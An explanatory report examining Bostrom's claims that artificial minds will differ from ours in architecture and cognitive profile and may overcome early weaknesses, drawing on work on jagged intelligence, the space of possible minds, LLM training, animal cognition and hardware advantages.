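# Why artificial minds may have strengths and weaknesses unlike ours, and whether their early weaknesses can be overcome

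## What is being claimed about artificial minds?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things that require intelligence in people, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or finding a way across a room. People have long asked whether such machines would think as we do. In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than any person, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that most AIs would probably be "extremely alien", and that early ones would have "very different profiles of cognitive strengths and weaknesses" from biological minds. He added in a parenthesis that they could eventually overcome their early weaknesses.

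The passage contains three claims about ability:

1. Machine minds will differ from ours in cognitive architecture, meaning the parts that make up a mind and the way they work together.
2. Early machine minds will differ from ours in cognitive profile, meaning the pattern of their abilities across different kinds of task.
3. Machine minds could overcome any weakness they have at the start.

This report calls them the architecture claim, the profile claim and the repair claim. Bostrom expects the first two to come true and offers the third only as a possibility. But the repair claim covers any initial weakness, so a single incurable one would refute it.

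Each claim can be false while the others are true. Two pocket calculators with quite different circuits do the same sums equally well, so different architectures need not produce different strengths and weaknesses. An accountant and a goalkeeper are good at different things despite having the same kind of brain, so different strengths don't imply different architectures. A machine with an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses might keep it permanently or lose it within a year.

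The architecture claim usually rests on the idea that human minds take up a small corner of the space of possible minds, meaning all the ways a mind could be built. But in the same chapter of his book, Bostrom describes whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain and running a detailed model of it on a computer. An emulation would be a machine with a human architecture, so the claim can only be about AI that people design or train without copying a brain. The repair claim relates to an example Bostrom gives shortly before the passage, of an early AI that is below human level in most respects but has a talent for programming and AI research. Roughly, the idea is that a mind good at a few of the right things can use them to build what it lacks.

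Bostrom also thinks that an AI's goals could diverge radically from people's, and that a machine would have love, hate or pride only if somebody made a deliberate, substantial effort to build them in. This is separate from the claim about strengths and weaknesses. You could know that a machine's sole aim is to make paperclips, an example from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), and have no idea whether it is better at geometry or at conversation. The 2003 paper already treated the two subjects separately, with one entry for motives and another for "psyches". In the second, Bostrom wrote that artificial intellects may easily avoid some human errors and biases but run a greater risk of mistakes "that not even the most hapless human would make". He said then only that their architecture may be quite unlike ours, but eleven years later he told readers to expect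 that it would be.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Turing saw that this might be unfair to the machine. A man who pretended to be a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. Similarly, machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that nobody need worry about it if some machine can play the game well anyway.

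That reply applies only to machines that pass. A machine may think perfectly well but fail because it has the wrong pattern of abilities for the game. Even a machine that passes may have to hide what it is good at. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764, and gets an answer that is wrong by a hundred. An instant, correct answer would reveal that the witness was a machine.

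### Profile and level

Calling a machine "about as clever as a person" describes its level, or overall standing. The profile claim is about its pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Here are invented scores for two minds on five abilities, each scaled so that the average adult gets 50.

| Ability | Mind A | Mind B |
|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | 60 | 98 |
| Recall of facts | 55 | 95 |
| Reading a diagram | 65 | 35 |
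| Planning a week's work | 60 | 42 |
| Learning a game from one demonstration | 60 | 30 |
| Average | 60 | 60 |

Mind A could be a fairly able person. Mind B might check accounts well, but letting it run the office would be a mistake. Their average ability is the same, so a single overall figure can't distinguish them.

A group at Google DeepMind has proposed a way to put a number on the difference. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start from the machine's score on each task, subtract the human average, and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. The result, *z*, is the machine's distance above or below people in units of ordinary human variation. They cap *z* at some limit, such as 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman skill does not swamp everything else.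 The average of the *z* values then gives the machine's level relative to people. Their standard deviation is the jaggedness index:

*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² ]

Here *N* is the number of tasks, *z*ᵢ is the capped score on task *i*, and *z̄* is the average of those scores. Suppose the human standard deviation is 20 points on every ability in the table. Both minds then have a *z̄* of 0.5, but *J* is 0.16 for Mind A and 1.50 for Mind B. *J* would be 0 for a machine that was better than people by the same margin at everything, or worse by the same margin at everything.

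The profile claim is about the whole column, but the index is only a summary and leaves out which abilities are high and which are low. If Mind B's column were turned upside down, so that it was hopeless at arithmetic and brilliant at picking up games, *J* would still be 1.50.

The word "jagged" goes back to a September 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, which described a "jagged technological frontier" between tasks that AI does easily and seemingly similar ones that it cannot do. O'Toole (2026) documents in *Phrase* that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, perhaps half remembering that paper, coined "jagged intelligence" in July 2024 for systems that solved complex mathematics problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger.

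These claims all compare machines with people. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". No one is equally good at everything, and even the average abilities of a large crowd are uneven, but a machine that is uneven in the same way counts as smooth on their definition. So a "weakness", in Bostrom's sense and in most writing since, is an ability in which a machine falls short of people. A different standard would reveal other weaknesses. Describing the computers of 1950, Turing gave the multiplication of 3540675445 by 7076345687 as an example of a single operation. By that standard people are very bad at arithmetic, though they rarely mind because everyone shares the weakness.

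Whether a machine counts as strong or weak also depends on which people and tasks we choose for the comparison. A machine that programs as well as a second-year student is strong compared with the average adult but weak compared with a professional. Psychologists drew up their lists of abilities by studying people, so a researcher who relies on such a list may overlook skills that only machines have, as Morris and colleagues warn.

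The repair claim could hold even if a machine's profile remained very unlike ours. Suppose Mind B's three low scores rise to 60 and its two high scores stay the same. It would no longer score below the average adult on anything, so it would have no weaknesses in comparison with humans. But its jaggedness index would still be about 0.90, more than five times Mind A's.

### How developers build a current system

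When Bostrom wrote, no general AI system existed to check these claims against. Many exist now, and most are built on large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to predict text.

A neural network is a program made up of layers of simple units, loosely inspired by brain cells. Each unit combines numbers from the layer below and passes the result upwards. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the strength of each connection, a number called a weight. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism lets the network draw on the other words that matter most at each point in a text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had about 175 billion weights, and the Chinese model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a short history of the field.

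In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers gather an enormous body of text and split it into tokens, which are often only parts of words. The network receives a stretch of text and produces a probability for every token that might come next. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, gives an example in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the word "deserved" should get a fairly high probability and "apocalypse" a very low one. A separate program then uses the word that actually came next, and an algorithm called back-propagation, to calculate how much to change each weight to make that word more probable next time. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the correct token. The error is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without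 limit as *p* approaches zero, so it is largest when the network is confident and wrong.

Developers repeat this step over a vast number of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The network learns whatever helps it predict the next token. A large enough network trained on enough text learns a great deal this way, though no one sets out to teach it subjects such as French or contract law at this stage.

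The resulting base model continues text. Given a question, it may well produce three more, because lists of questions are common on the internet. To make it answer questions, developers train it further on examples of good replies and then apply reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's attempts and make the high-scoring kind more likely. The scores can come from workers who compare several replies to the same request and choose the best. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT and then for ChatGPT, which it released to the public in November 2022.

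Scores can also come from an automatic check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, a program tests whether the answer is right, and training reinforces whatever led to the right answers. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (December 2025), Karpathy named OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, as the first demonstration of a model trained this way. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problems. During this training, models learn to write out intermediate calculations, go back over them and try other approaches before giving a final answer.

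This written working is called the model's chain of thought, and a model that produces it at length is called a reasoning model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answers that it is a sugar cube, then justifies the answer line by line, for example by saying that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning model first checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, then gives the right answer, coffee beans. Producing the additional text takes more computing power every time someone uses the model.

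The last step is to connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a programming environment or a store of notes. Software around the model, known as scaffolding, runs a loop in which the model writes a command, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. The loop continues until the task is finished or something goes wrong. This kind of system is called an AI agent. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* reports that by mid-2026 developers were testing their leading models mainly on long agent tasks and less on single questions.

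Tools make it harder to say what a machine's strengths and weaknesses are. A model that is poor at long multiplication can do it well with a calculator, and so can a person. Morris and colleagues compare models without tools to people without tools, but accept that tools could substantially change the performance of both. For Bostrom's claim that early weaknesses can be overcome, it seems fairer to include tools, because the claim is about what a machine mind could come to do by any means.

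This way of building a mind only partly supports the architecture claim. Karpathy thinks that everything about it differs from what produced animals: the network, the data, the training algorithms, and especially the pressures that shape the result. He wrote that developers are "summoning ghosts". Only the network is architecture in the strict sense, and the rest is closer to upbringing. These differences give a reason to expect an unusual profile, but they don't show that there is one. The network isn't wholly foreign either, since its designers took the basic idea from the brain, and people wrote most of the text it learns from.

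## How varied could minds be?

The phrase "space of possible minds" comes from a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and computer scientist. Sloman argued against the idea that a single boundary separates things with minds from things without them. He wrote that the space has many divisions and "is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy" (quoted in Philip Ball's *The Book of Minds*, 2022). Infants, adults, chimpanzees, mice and computers differ from one another in several ways, and a thermostat is at only one of the space's many extremes. Sloman proposed to survey what different systems can and can't do, then explain the differences by how each system works.

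In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy lists the divisions Sloman suggested. A mind may do one thing at a time or many at once. It may or may not be able to model other minds, draw logical inferences, put off a goal or accept new programming.

In a 1996 talk, *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, Sloman described a "design space" of ways to build a behaving system and a "niche space" of requirements that a system might have to meet. Several designs usually suit any one niche, each with its own trade-offs. Turing's imitation game is a tiny region of niche space, and a machine that passed it easily might still be unable to learn to fly an airliner.

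These two spaces help distinguish the architecture claim from the profile claim. A mind's architecture is its place in design space, and its cognitive profile is how well that design does in each niche. Ivan Havel, whom Yampolskiy quotes, pictured a separate space of abilities, with one axis for each ability and one point for each mind. Mind B's five scores in the earlier table would be its coordinates. The two pocket calculators mentioned earlier are far apart in design space but share a point in Havel's space, so abilities might vary much less than designs do.

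Sloman also asked how one design can change into another. A tadpole can become a frog, and a helpless infant can become a quantum physicist, but he suspected that no change of surroundings would turn a frog's egg into a giraffe. Some changes require many generations or an engineer to rebuild the system. Similarly, a machine may be able to overcome some weaknesses by learning, while others may require a new design. After such a redesign, it would be arguable whether the old machine had overcome its weakness or a different machine had replaced it.

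### Humans as a dot

In his essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky maps the possible kinds of mind. All human beings fit into one tiny dot on the map, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much. The region around the dot contains minds that may be far cleverer than us but are still recognisably people. The next region contains the minds such people might grow into, and the rest of the map contains all other possible minds.

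He writes that two AI designs might have less in common than you have with a petunia. You and the petunia at least share ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years. The word "AI", like a word for everything that isn't a duck, covers so much that he regards "What will AIs do?" as a trick question.

Yudkowsky supports this with a counting argument about the minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or less, where a bit is a choice between 0 and 1. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible specifications, so there are about 2 to the power of a trillion of them, a number with some 300 billion digits. Each one is a possible exception to any claim that all minds do something or that none do, so Yudkowsky concludes that we should resist making either kind of claim.

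The argument is easier to check with three bits. Suppose the first bit records whether a mind can model other minds, the second whether it can reason logically, and the third whether it accepts new programming. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 designs, from 000, which can do none of these things, to 111, which can do them all. "Every mind can reason logically" is false for four designs. The narrower claim "Every mind that can reason logically can also model other minds" is still false for 010 and 011, although the two abilities go together in people.

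In this example every combination is possible, so counterexamples are guaranteed. For real minds, the argument relies on the number of possible designs. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of being a counterexample to some claim, independently of the others. The probability that the claim holds for all *N* designs is 0.99ᴺ, which is 92% for eight designs, 0.004% for a thousand, and effectively zero for 2 to the power of a trillion.

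But the chance of a counterexample may be zero. No three-bit design can record four independent choices, however many designs there are. Yudkowsky allows for this by claiming only that there is a mind with "almost any kind of logically consistent property". The designs also aren't independent, since vast numbers of trillion-bit strings are gibberish or describe minds that behave identically. The number of possible designs is a good reason to distrust a sweeping claim about minds, but refuting one still requires a counterexample.

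We also can't use the count to predict which minds people will build. Suppose a company makes a thousand machines from the three-bit list, 990 of design 111 and ten of design 110. "Every mind can reason logically" would then be true of every machine in existence, though still false of the space as a whole. Someone who predicted from the list that half the machines would be unable to reason would be wrong about five hundred of them.

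Bostrom's claim that *most* AIs would *probably* be alien is about how common such machines will be. The size of the space of possible minds can't establish that without some reason to expect engineers to build minds far from ours, such as the differences in hardware and upbringing discussed in the next section. The claim that early weaknesses can be overcome has a similar gap. There may well be a possible mind that is at least as good as people at everything, but there would also need to be a way to get to it from existing machines.

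The range of possible minds doesn't tell us which kinds are likely to exist. *Artificial Fun* (2016) argues that most possible minds are more intelligent than ours because human minds can perform only a limited number of cognitive algorithms. Similarly, most possible books of up to a billion pages are longer than *War and Peace*, but that doesn't tell us how long the books in a library are.

### Minds as numbers

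Yampolskiy tries to describe the space of possible minds mathematically. He argues that if materialism is true, accurate software simulations of human and animal minds are possible, so we can treat every mind as a program. A program is a string of 0s and 1s, which can be read as a whole number. Each mind is therefore a whole number whose corresponding program shows intelligence when it has a real or simulated body to act through.

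He then proves that there are infinitely many minds. You could copy a mind whose favourite number is *N* and change the copy's favourite number to *N* + 1. If a single fact is enough to make two minds different, the copy is a new mind, and you can repeat the step for ever. The set of minds is also countable, meaning that you could in principle list them all by number. There is a smallest mind but no largest, although the laws of physics limit how large a mind anyone could build.

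A simple program could produce the whole list by going through the whole numbers and keeping those that are minds, but recognising them is difficult. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, rules out any general procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial kind of behaviour. Yampolskiy suggests giving the test for a mind an arbitrary time limit. It would then always finish, but would presumably miss some very slow minds.

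The infinity proof works given his assumptions, but it shows very little about variety. Its infinitely many minds could differ only in their favourite number and get the same score on almost any test. A second proof adds a delay after every step of a program, first of one nanosecond, then two, and so on. The resulting minds differ in speed but not in their underlying ability to solve problems. Both proofs would still hold if every mind had much the same architecture as ours.

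Infinity also makes it harder to say what "most minds" are like. You can't choose a whole number at random so that each is equally likely, because the probabilities must add up to one, and equal probabilities add up to zero if each is zero or to infinity if each is positive. Counting along a list doesn't work either, because the result depends on the order. In the usual order, half of all whole numbers are even. But if you list two odd numbers before each even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on), every number still appears exactly once and only a third of the list is even.

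The claim that most possible minds are alien has no definite meaning until someone says how much weight each mind gets. Yampolskiy leaves the distribution of minds to a future science he calls intellectology. Yet he expects this science to highlight the "inhumanity of most possible minds", which already assumes something about that distribution.

He also argues that no human could fully understand some minds, because a human mind has a finite number of states and those minds have far more. But a person can sometimes understand something without having a separate mental state for each of its states. A mechanical counter with enough digits has more states than a brain, yet anyone can see that it will add one each time. Some larger minds may have no such simple pattern, but we can't infer that from their size alone.

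### The minds we have met

Other animals are the only non-human minds that people have been able to observe without building them. Octopuses are a favourite example. Their ancestors split from ours about 600 million years ago, and their nervous system has a radically different architecture, as the philosophy blog SelfAwarePatterns notes in *Why I still think Turing's insight matters* (2025).

Octopuses' behaviour is less foreign. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Murray Shanahan (2024) cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who spent ten years following and watching octopuses. Godfrey-Smith describes close attention to new things, apparent moods such as playfulness and stress, and a habit of throwing objects at other octopuses. A scientific report for the UK government listed eight signs of sentience (the capacity to feel) and found with high confidence that octopuses show seven. Nicholas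 Humphrey objects that octopuses aren't natural psychologists and don't regard each other as selves.

If Humphrey is right about octopuses' social understanding, it is markedly weak by human standards, though their curiosity is very familiar. Tests for sentience don't measure problem-solving, so they can't give an octopus's full cognitive profile. Octopuses do show that a nervous system very different from ours can produce behaviour that people readily recognise.

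The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is much stranger. It is a giant single cell with no neurons, but when an experimenter puts it in a maze or among scattered pieces of food, it connects the food by short, efficient paths. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, describe how. The mould's body is a network of tubes, and tubes that carry a lot of fluid become better at carrying it. The flow settles into the pattern that minimises

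½ Σ (*L*/*D*) *Q*²

where *L* is the length of a tube, *D* is how easily fluid passes through it, *Q* is the flow, and the sum runs over all the tubes. What flows into each junction must also flow out, except where there is a source or a sink.

Suppose two tubes join the same pair of food sources and are identical except that one is twice as long. If three units of fluid have to cross, the sum is smallest when two take the short tube and one takes the long tube. The short tube is then reinforced more than the long one, so its share grows further. No part of the mould works out the route in advance, and the experimenter's maze helps by restricting where the mould can go. Solé and colleagues therefore count the mould and the maze together as a hybrid system. This system is good at finding paths but not at much else.

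Sloman points out that many mammals can walk, find their mother's nipple and even run with the herd soon after birth, while a human baby can do almost none of this. A test of newborns would rank humans near the bottom and miss the baby's advantage, which is its potential to learn and to change its own architecture. This is a partial precedent for Bostrom's suggestion that a mind could outgrow its initial weaknesses, but it doesn't tell us which machines have that potential.

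Solé and colleagues place many such systems on maps. One map arranges animals, robots and software by computational complexity, interaction between agents, and agency. Ant colonies consist of simple individuals that interact a great deal. Artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency, and large areas of the map are empty.

Solé and colleagues define agency as how much a system's own choices matter to its survival. They write *J*(π) for the system's expected total viability when it follows a policy π, where viability is its distance from irreversible breakdown. Agency is |∂*J*/∂π|, or how much *J* changes when the policy changes. It is high for a mouse running from a cat and close to zero for a chatbot, because the chatbot's owners can pause, copy or restart it whatever it replies.

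They attribute the empty areas to accidents of evolution, physical constraints and the limits of current engineering, and expect hybrids of living and artificial parts to fill some of them. But they don't measure positions on a common scale, so the size of a gap partly depends on which axes they chose and where they placed each system.

Looking only at animals can also make the range of possible minds seem smaller than it is, because all animals share distant ancestors and come from lineages that had to survive. Karpathy, in *The space of minds* (November 2025), calls animal intelligence "only a single point (or a little cloud)" and considers language models our first contact with a different kind. Minds can therefore differ at least as much as a person, an octopus and an ant colony do, and nobody knows how much more.

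### Near in one respect, far in another

Shanahan, who works on AI at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, takes Sloman's space to include extraterrestrial minds and forms of life that could have evolved but never did. In an earlier talk, *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), he suggested that aspects of consciousness that occur together in people might occur separately in a machine. For instance, a machine might be aware of its surroundings but feel no emotion and be unable to suffer. This is close to the profile claim, but it concerns aspects of consciousness rather than abilities.

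Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, plots minds by human-likeness and capacity for consciousness, with a brick at the bottom of both scales. Chat systems of the kind he considers, those from early 2024 without tools or memory between conversations, are hard to place. They use language much as people do, but in other ways they are more exotic than a bee, an octopus or a cat, all of which have bodies and share our biological heritage. For example, you can stop a language model between two tokens for a year and get the same output when it resumes, whereas a mouse can't pause halfway through an escape.

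A system can be very close to us in one respect and very far away in another. A single scale of human-likeness doesn't show this mixture, and neither does Bostrom's word "alien".

The corner of Shanahan's diagram for minds that are highly conscious but utterly unlike us is empty. He calls it the void of inscrutability. Yudkowsky's count of possible minds, two to the power of a trillion, would seem to make it likely that some belong there. Shanahan, following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, replies that we learn to use the word "conscious" among creatures whose behaviour we can make sense of in a shared world. If a thing's behaviour is completely unintelligible, he thinks, the word doesn't apply to it, and there is no hidden fact about whether it is conscious.

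Even if this view of consciousness is right, it doesn't apply to ability. A machine that opened every lock in the building would be good at opening locks, even if nobody could understand anything else about it.

### Can every general reasoner think the same thoughts?

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computation, argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that despite these differences, a human brain can think anything that an artificial general intelligence can. He reasons that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. In his view, the only limits are speed and memory, and technology can equalise both.

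Deutsch uses "thinking" to mean creating explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that anything that thinks must do so in fundamentally the same way, by making guesses and criticising them. He didn't believe that any AI of 2019 could do this, so his argument concerns general reasoners, not chess programs. If he is right, no machine will ever be as far above us intellectually as we are above insects. But his argument would also support the claim that the early weaknesses of artificial minds can be overcome, because a machine capable of general reasoning could in principle think anything that we can.

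Mathematicians have proved that a machine with unlimited memory can be universal, meaning that it can run any computer program. Yampolskiy mentions a universal Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, with only four states, six symbols and 22 instructions. With enough tape and time, it could run any program that a data centre can run, but it would be impractically slow.

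In principle, a person could run GPT-3 with pencil and paper. Each token requires roughly one multiplication for each of the model's 175 billion weights. At one multiplication a second, without sleep, the first token would take more than 5,500 years. The person and the computer can carry out the same computation, but only the computer is fast enough to write a letter with it.

Universal machines can differ in how many steps they need to do the same task. Suppose a task takes one machine *T* steps, and a second machine needs *k* steps to imitate each of them. The second machine then needs *kT* steps. If *k* is 2, this is a nuisance, but if *k* is a trillion, the task is practically out of reach. Universality guarantees only that the second machine can do the task eventually. The machines may also be fast at different operations, so that each does some tasks quickly and others very slowly.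 This is enough to give two universal machines very different cognitive profiles.

Deutsch answers that we can use tools. A commenter in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, an online discussion of his views, quotes a passage in which he cites Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Another commenter objects that a tool's computation isn't the same as its user's understanding. You might build a computer that simulated a human being perfectly and still not understand the human being. The commenter allows that hardware joined seamlessly to the brain might be different, but the profile claim compares early machines with unaided people, and a person with such hardware is no longer unaided.

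Differences in people's abilities are awkward for Deutsch's view. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast told him that 21–24% of Americans fall into the lowest band of a national literacy survey, and that people in this band can't do basic tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. If some of them couldn't explain quantum computing even in principle, then human brains don't all have the same reach. If they all could, then minds with the same reach can differ enormously in what they manage to do. The profile claim is compatible with both possibilities.

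Yampolskiy writes that a mind with unlimited resources could solve any problem by brute force. Real minds don't have the resources to do this. There are about 4.4 × 10³⁰ different round trips through 30 cities, and a machine that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 140,000 years. Good route-planning software finds the shortest in moments because it rules out almost all of them without checking each one. Any mind with limited resources depends on shortcuts like this, and a shortcut that works for one kind of problem may be useless for another.

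Yampolskiy suggests classifying minds by the kinds of problem they can solve efficiently. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) similarly treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, and argues that reducing it to a single number would be arbitrary. Two minds could both be general reasoners in Deutsch's sense and still be good at different things. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall uses the word "allohuman" for a machine that is as capable as a human being but in different areas.

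## How do hardware and living conditions shape what a mind does well?

A mind's strengths depend partly on the conditions it works in. An animal that gets one glimpse of a predator needs different abilities from a program that can study ten million photographs before anyone tests it. Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that much of what is distinctive about human thinking comes from three limits: we have little time to learn, we each have one brain of fixed power, and we can't copy the contents of one brain into another. Machines don't have to share these limits, though other animals do.

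### Little time, one brain, no copying

Even a long and safe life provides less than a million hours of experience, and a person who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not survive long enough to see them. Griffiths infers that people have to learn a great deal from little data, which takes a good inductive bias. Inductive bias is everything apart from the data that affects what a learner concludes. A gazelle can run soon after birth because of its inductive bias, while a robot that learns to move its joints by trial and error relies on data.

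Lifespan also affects how long it makes sense to explore. Trying a new restaurant is worthwhile if you will live in the town for another ten years, but less so on your last evening there. Griffiths mentions this as a possible explanation of childhood, when people have the most time left to use what they learn. A machine with no fixed lifespan could keep exploring for much longer.

Developers can often improve a machine just by collecting more data. GPT-3 learned from over 400 billion tokens, and Griffiths calculates that someone speaking 150 words a minute without a break would take more than 5,000 years to say that many words. So we should expect a machine without our limit on time to know far more than any person, but perhaps to need far more examples of each thing. The comparison slightly overstates how efficiently people learn, because evolution did some of our learning before we were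 born, which Griffiths likens to pretraining.

Engineers can also deliberately impose the human limit of learning from little data. In a method called metalearning, an inner loop trains a network on a small task with little data. An outer loop, which plays roughly the role evolution played for us, adjusts the network's starting weights until this brief training works well across many tasks.

Limited computation leads people to break problems into parts and reuse old solutions, because one brain can't search through every possibility. Any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but a table of all the shortest solutions would be gigantic. The fastest human solvers use around 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences and aim for intermediate goals, such as completing one side. The whole method fits in a booklet. A mind with enough computing power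 wouldn't need the intermediate goals. Griffiths thinks this is why experts find some moves by Go programs alien. The programs choose whatever gives a small expected advantage many moves later, so there may be no nearer goal for an expert to recognise.

Griffiths describes the underlying trade-off with an idea called rational metareasoning. A thinker should choose the computation *c* that maximises

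max over *a* of E_c[*u*(*a*)] − cost(*c*)

where E_c[*u*(*a*)] is how good action *a* looks, on average, after the computation. Suppose a minute's thought leads to a chess move worth 6 points and an hour's thought to a move worth 8, and thinking costs a person 0.1 points a minute. The quick move is then worth 5.9 points after costs and the slow one only 2, so the person should settle for the quick one. For a machine that thinks a thousand times faster, the same hour's worth of thought costs 0.006 points and is well worth it. Some human mistakes are therefore the price of sensible shortcuts, and a machine with more computing power would have less reason to make them.

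The third limit is on communication. When a person dies, everything they have learned is lost, whereas a machine could send its data to another machine first. People get round this with teaching, language, writing and institutions, which let knowledge build up over generations. Griffiths compares this cumulative culture to an algorithm that computers use to update beliefs. Suppose 50 people in a village hold one theory of why crops fail and 50 hold another, and then there is a bad harvest that was twice as likely under the first theory. If the next hundred villagers choose teachers in proportion to how well each theory predicted the harvest, about 67 will learn the first theory. This matches the two-thirds probability given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, even though no villager does the calculation.

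Griffiths suggests that machines might lack language and teaching because they can transfer data directly. But developers may give machines these abilities even if the machines can do without them. Language models have language because people trained them on human writing, and reasoning models break problems into steps much as we do. Griffiths accepts that machines may resemble us where they share our limits. For example, a space probe with little power and a slow radio link has to act on its own and make the most of scarce data. He still expects a distinctly human kind of intelligence to remain.

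### Faster parts and bigger memories

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists ten advantages available to digital minds, five of which concern hardware. AI Impacts reproduces the list in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

| Hardware | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each element | About 200 operations a second | About 2 billion a second |
| Speed of signals | At most 120 metres a second | 300 million metres a second |
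| Number of elements | Just under 100 billion neurons | Can fill a warehouse or more |
| Memory | Four or five chunks in working memory; perhaps a billion bits in long-term memory | Much larger |
| Reliability | Noisy neurons; tires within hours | Precise; doesn't tire |

The speed of a mind's basic components probably has the most direct effect on what it does well or badly. A neuron that fires 200 times a second can fire 100 times in half a second, so if you recognise a friend in that time, your brain has done it in about a hundred sequential steps at most. A processor running at 2 billion steps a second gets through a billion in the same time. The brain compensates by having billions of neurons work at once. This is excellent for seeing, where many parts of an image must be processed together, but helps much less with a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before.

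Adding processors doesn't remove this difficulty for machines either. Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, cites Amdahl's law, which gives the increase in speed from using *n* processors when a fraction *f* of the work can run in parallel:

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*]

If 90% of a task can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it only 9.9 times faster, and no number can make it more than ten times faster. The extra processors may be more useful for taking on a larger problem. A mind with them might consider more things at once without thinking any faster.

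The speed of nerve signals limits the size of a brain. At Bostrom's figure of 120 metres a second, a signal can cross a brain and return within 10 milliseconds only if the brain is at most 0.6 metres across, which gives a sphere of about 0.11 cubic metres. An electronic system could be as big as a dwarf planet and meet the same time limit. But dozens of human brains would fit into 0.11 cubic metres, so signal speed doesn't explain any weakness we have now. Skull size and the energy that brain tissue uses are tighter constraints.

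The other five advantages concern software. Developers can edit and copy a digital mind. The copies can share a goal without the internal conflicts of a human organisation, and they can swap memories as data files. Bostrom also expects new mental modules. Seeing takes a massive amount of computation, but it feels easier to us than textbook geometry because we have dedicated neural machinery for it. A digital mind with similar machinery for programming or business strategy might find those just as easy. According to Sotala, a "codic cortex" for programming would need to recognise when two differently written programs carry out the same procedure, much as our visual system recognises an object as blue under yellow or red light.

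Sotala sorts the advantages of digital minds into four categories: hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and human handicaps. The human handicaps add the most to Bostrom's list. When people are asked how much a company will grow over the next five years, they tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far. They may also believe things because doing so is socially useful. Sotala suggests that an AI might never have such biases, though one that learns from human writing could presumably pick some up.

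He also points out that much of the list, including designing new modules, sharing skills and correcting biases, depends on how easy a mind is to understand and modify. If general intelligence turns out to be a large collection of special tricks, improving it could be slow.

A mind may not share the strengths of its hardware. Yudkowsky (2002) warned in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* that the advantages of ordinary computer programs would not necessarily carry over to AI, just as an amoeba's traits do not necessarily carry over to a person made of cells. For example, a language model can get a long multiplication wrong even though it runs on chips that multiply almost perfectly.

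### What evolution can't redesign

Yudkowsky's paper also contrasts how evolution and engineers design things. Natural selection has no foresight, so it favours a change only if the change is useful straight away. This makes it very bad at producing changes that work only in combination. Suppose two mutations are harmful separately but useful together, and each occurs in one birth in a million. Both will occur in the same newborn about once in a trillion births. An engineer who understood the system could make both changes at once.

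Yudkowsky's example is the genetic code. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters called codons, and the 64 codons specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many of them are redundant. Reassigning a redundant codon to a new amino acid would let a body make a wider range of proteins. But that codon already occurs all over the genome, so changing its meaning would damage proteins throughout the body unless millions of simultaneous mutations replaced it with an equivalent codon. The inefficient code has therefore persisted.

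Evolution builds complicated organs by adding one useful part at a time. If an eye required five genes, and each independently occurred in 20% of a population, only one individual in 3,125 would have all five. So a new part that depends on four others can spread only after those four have become common.

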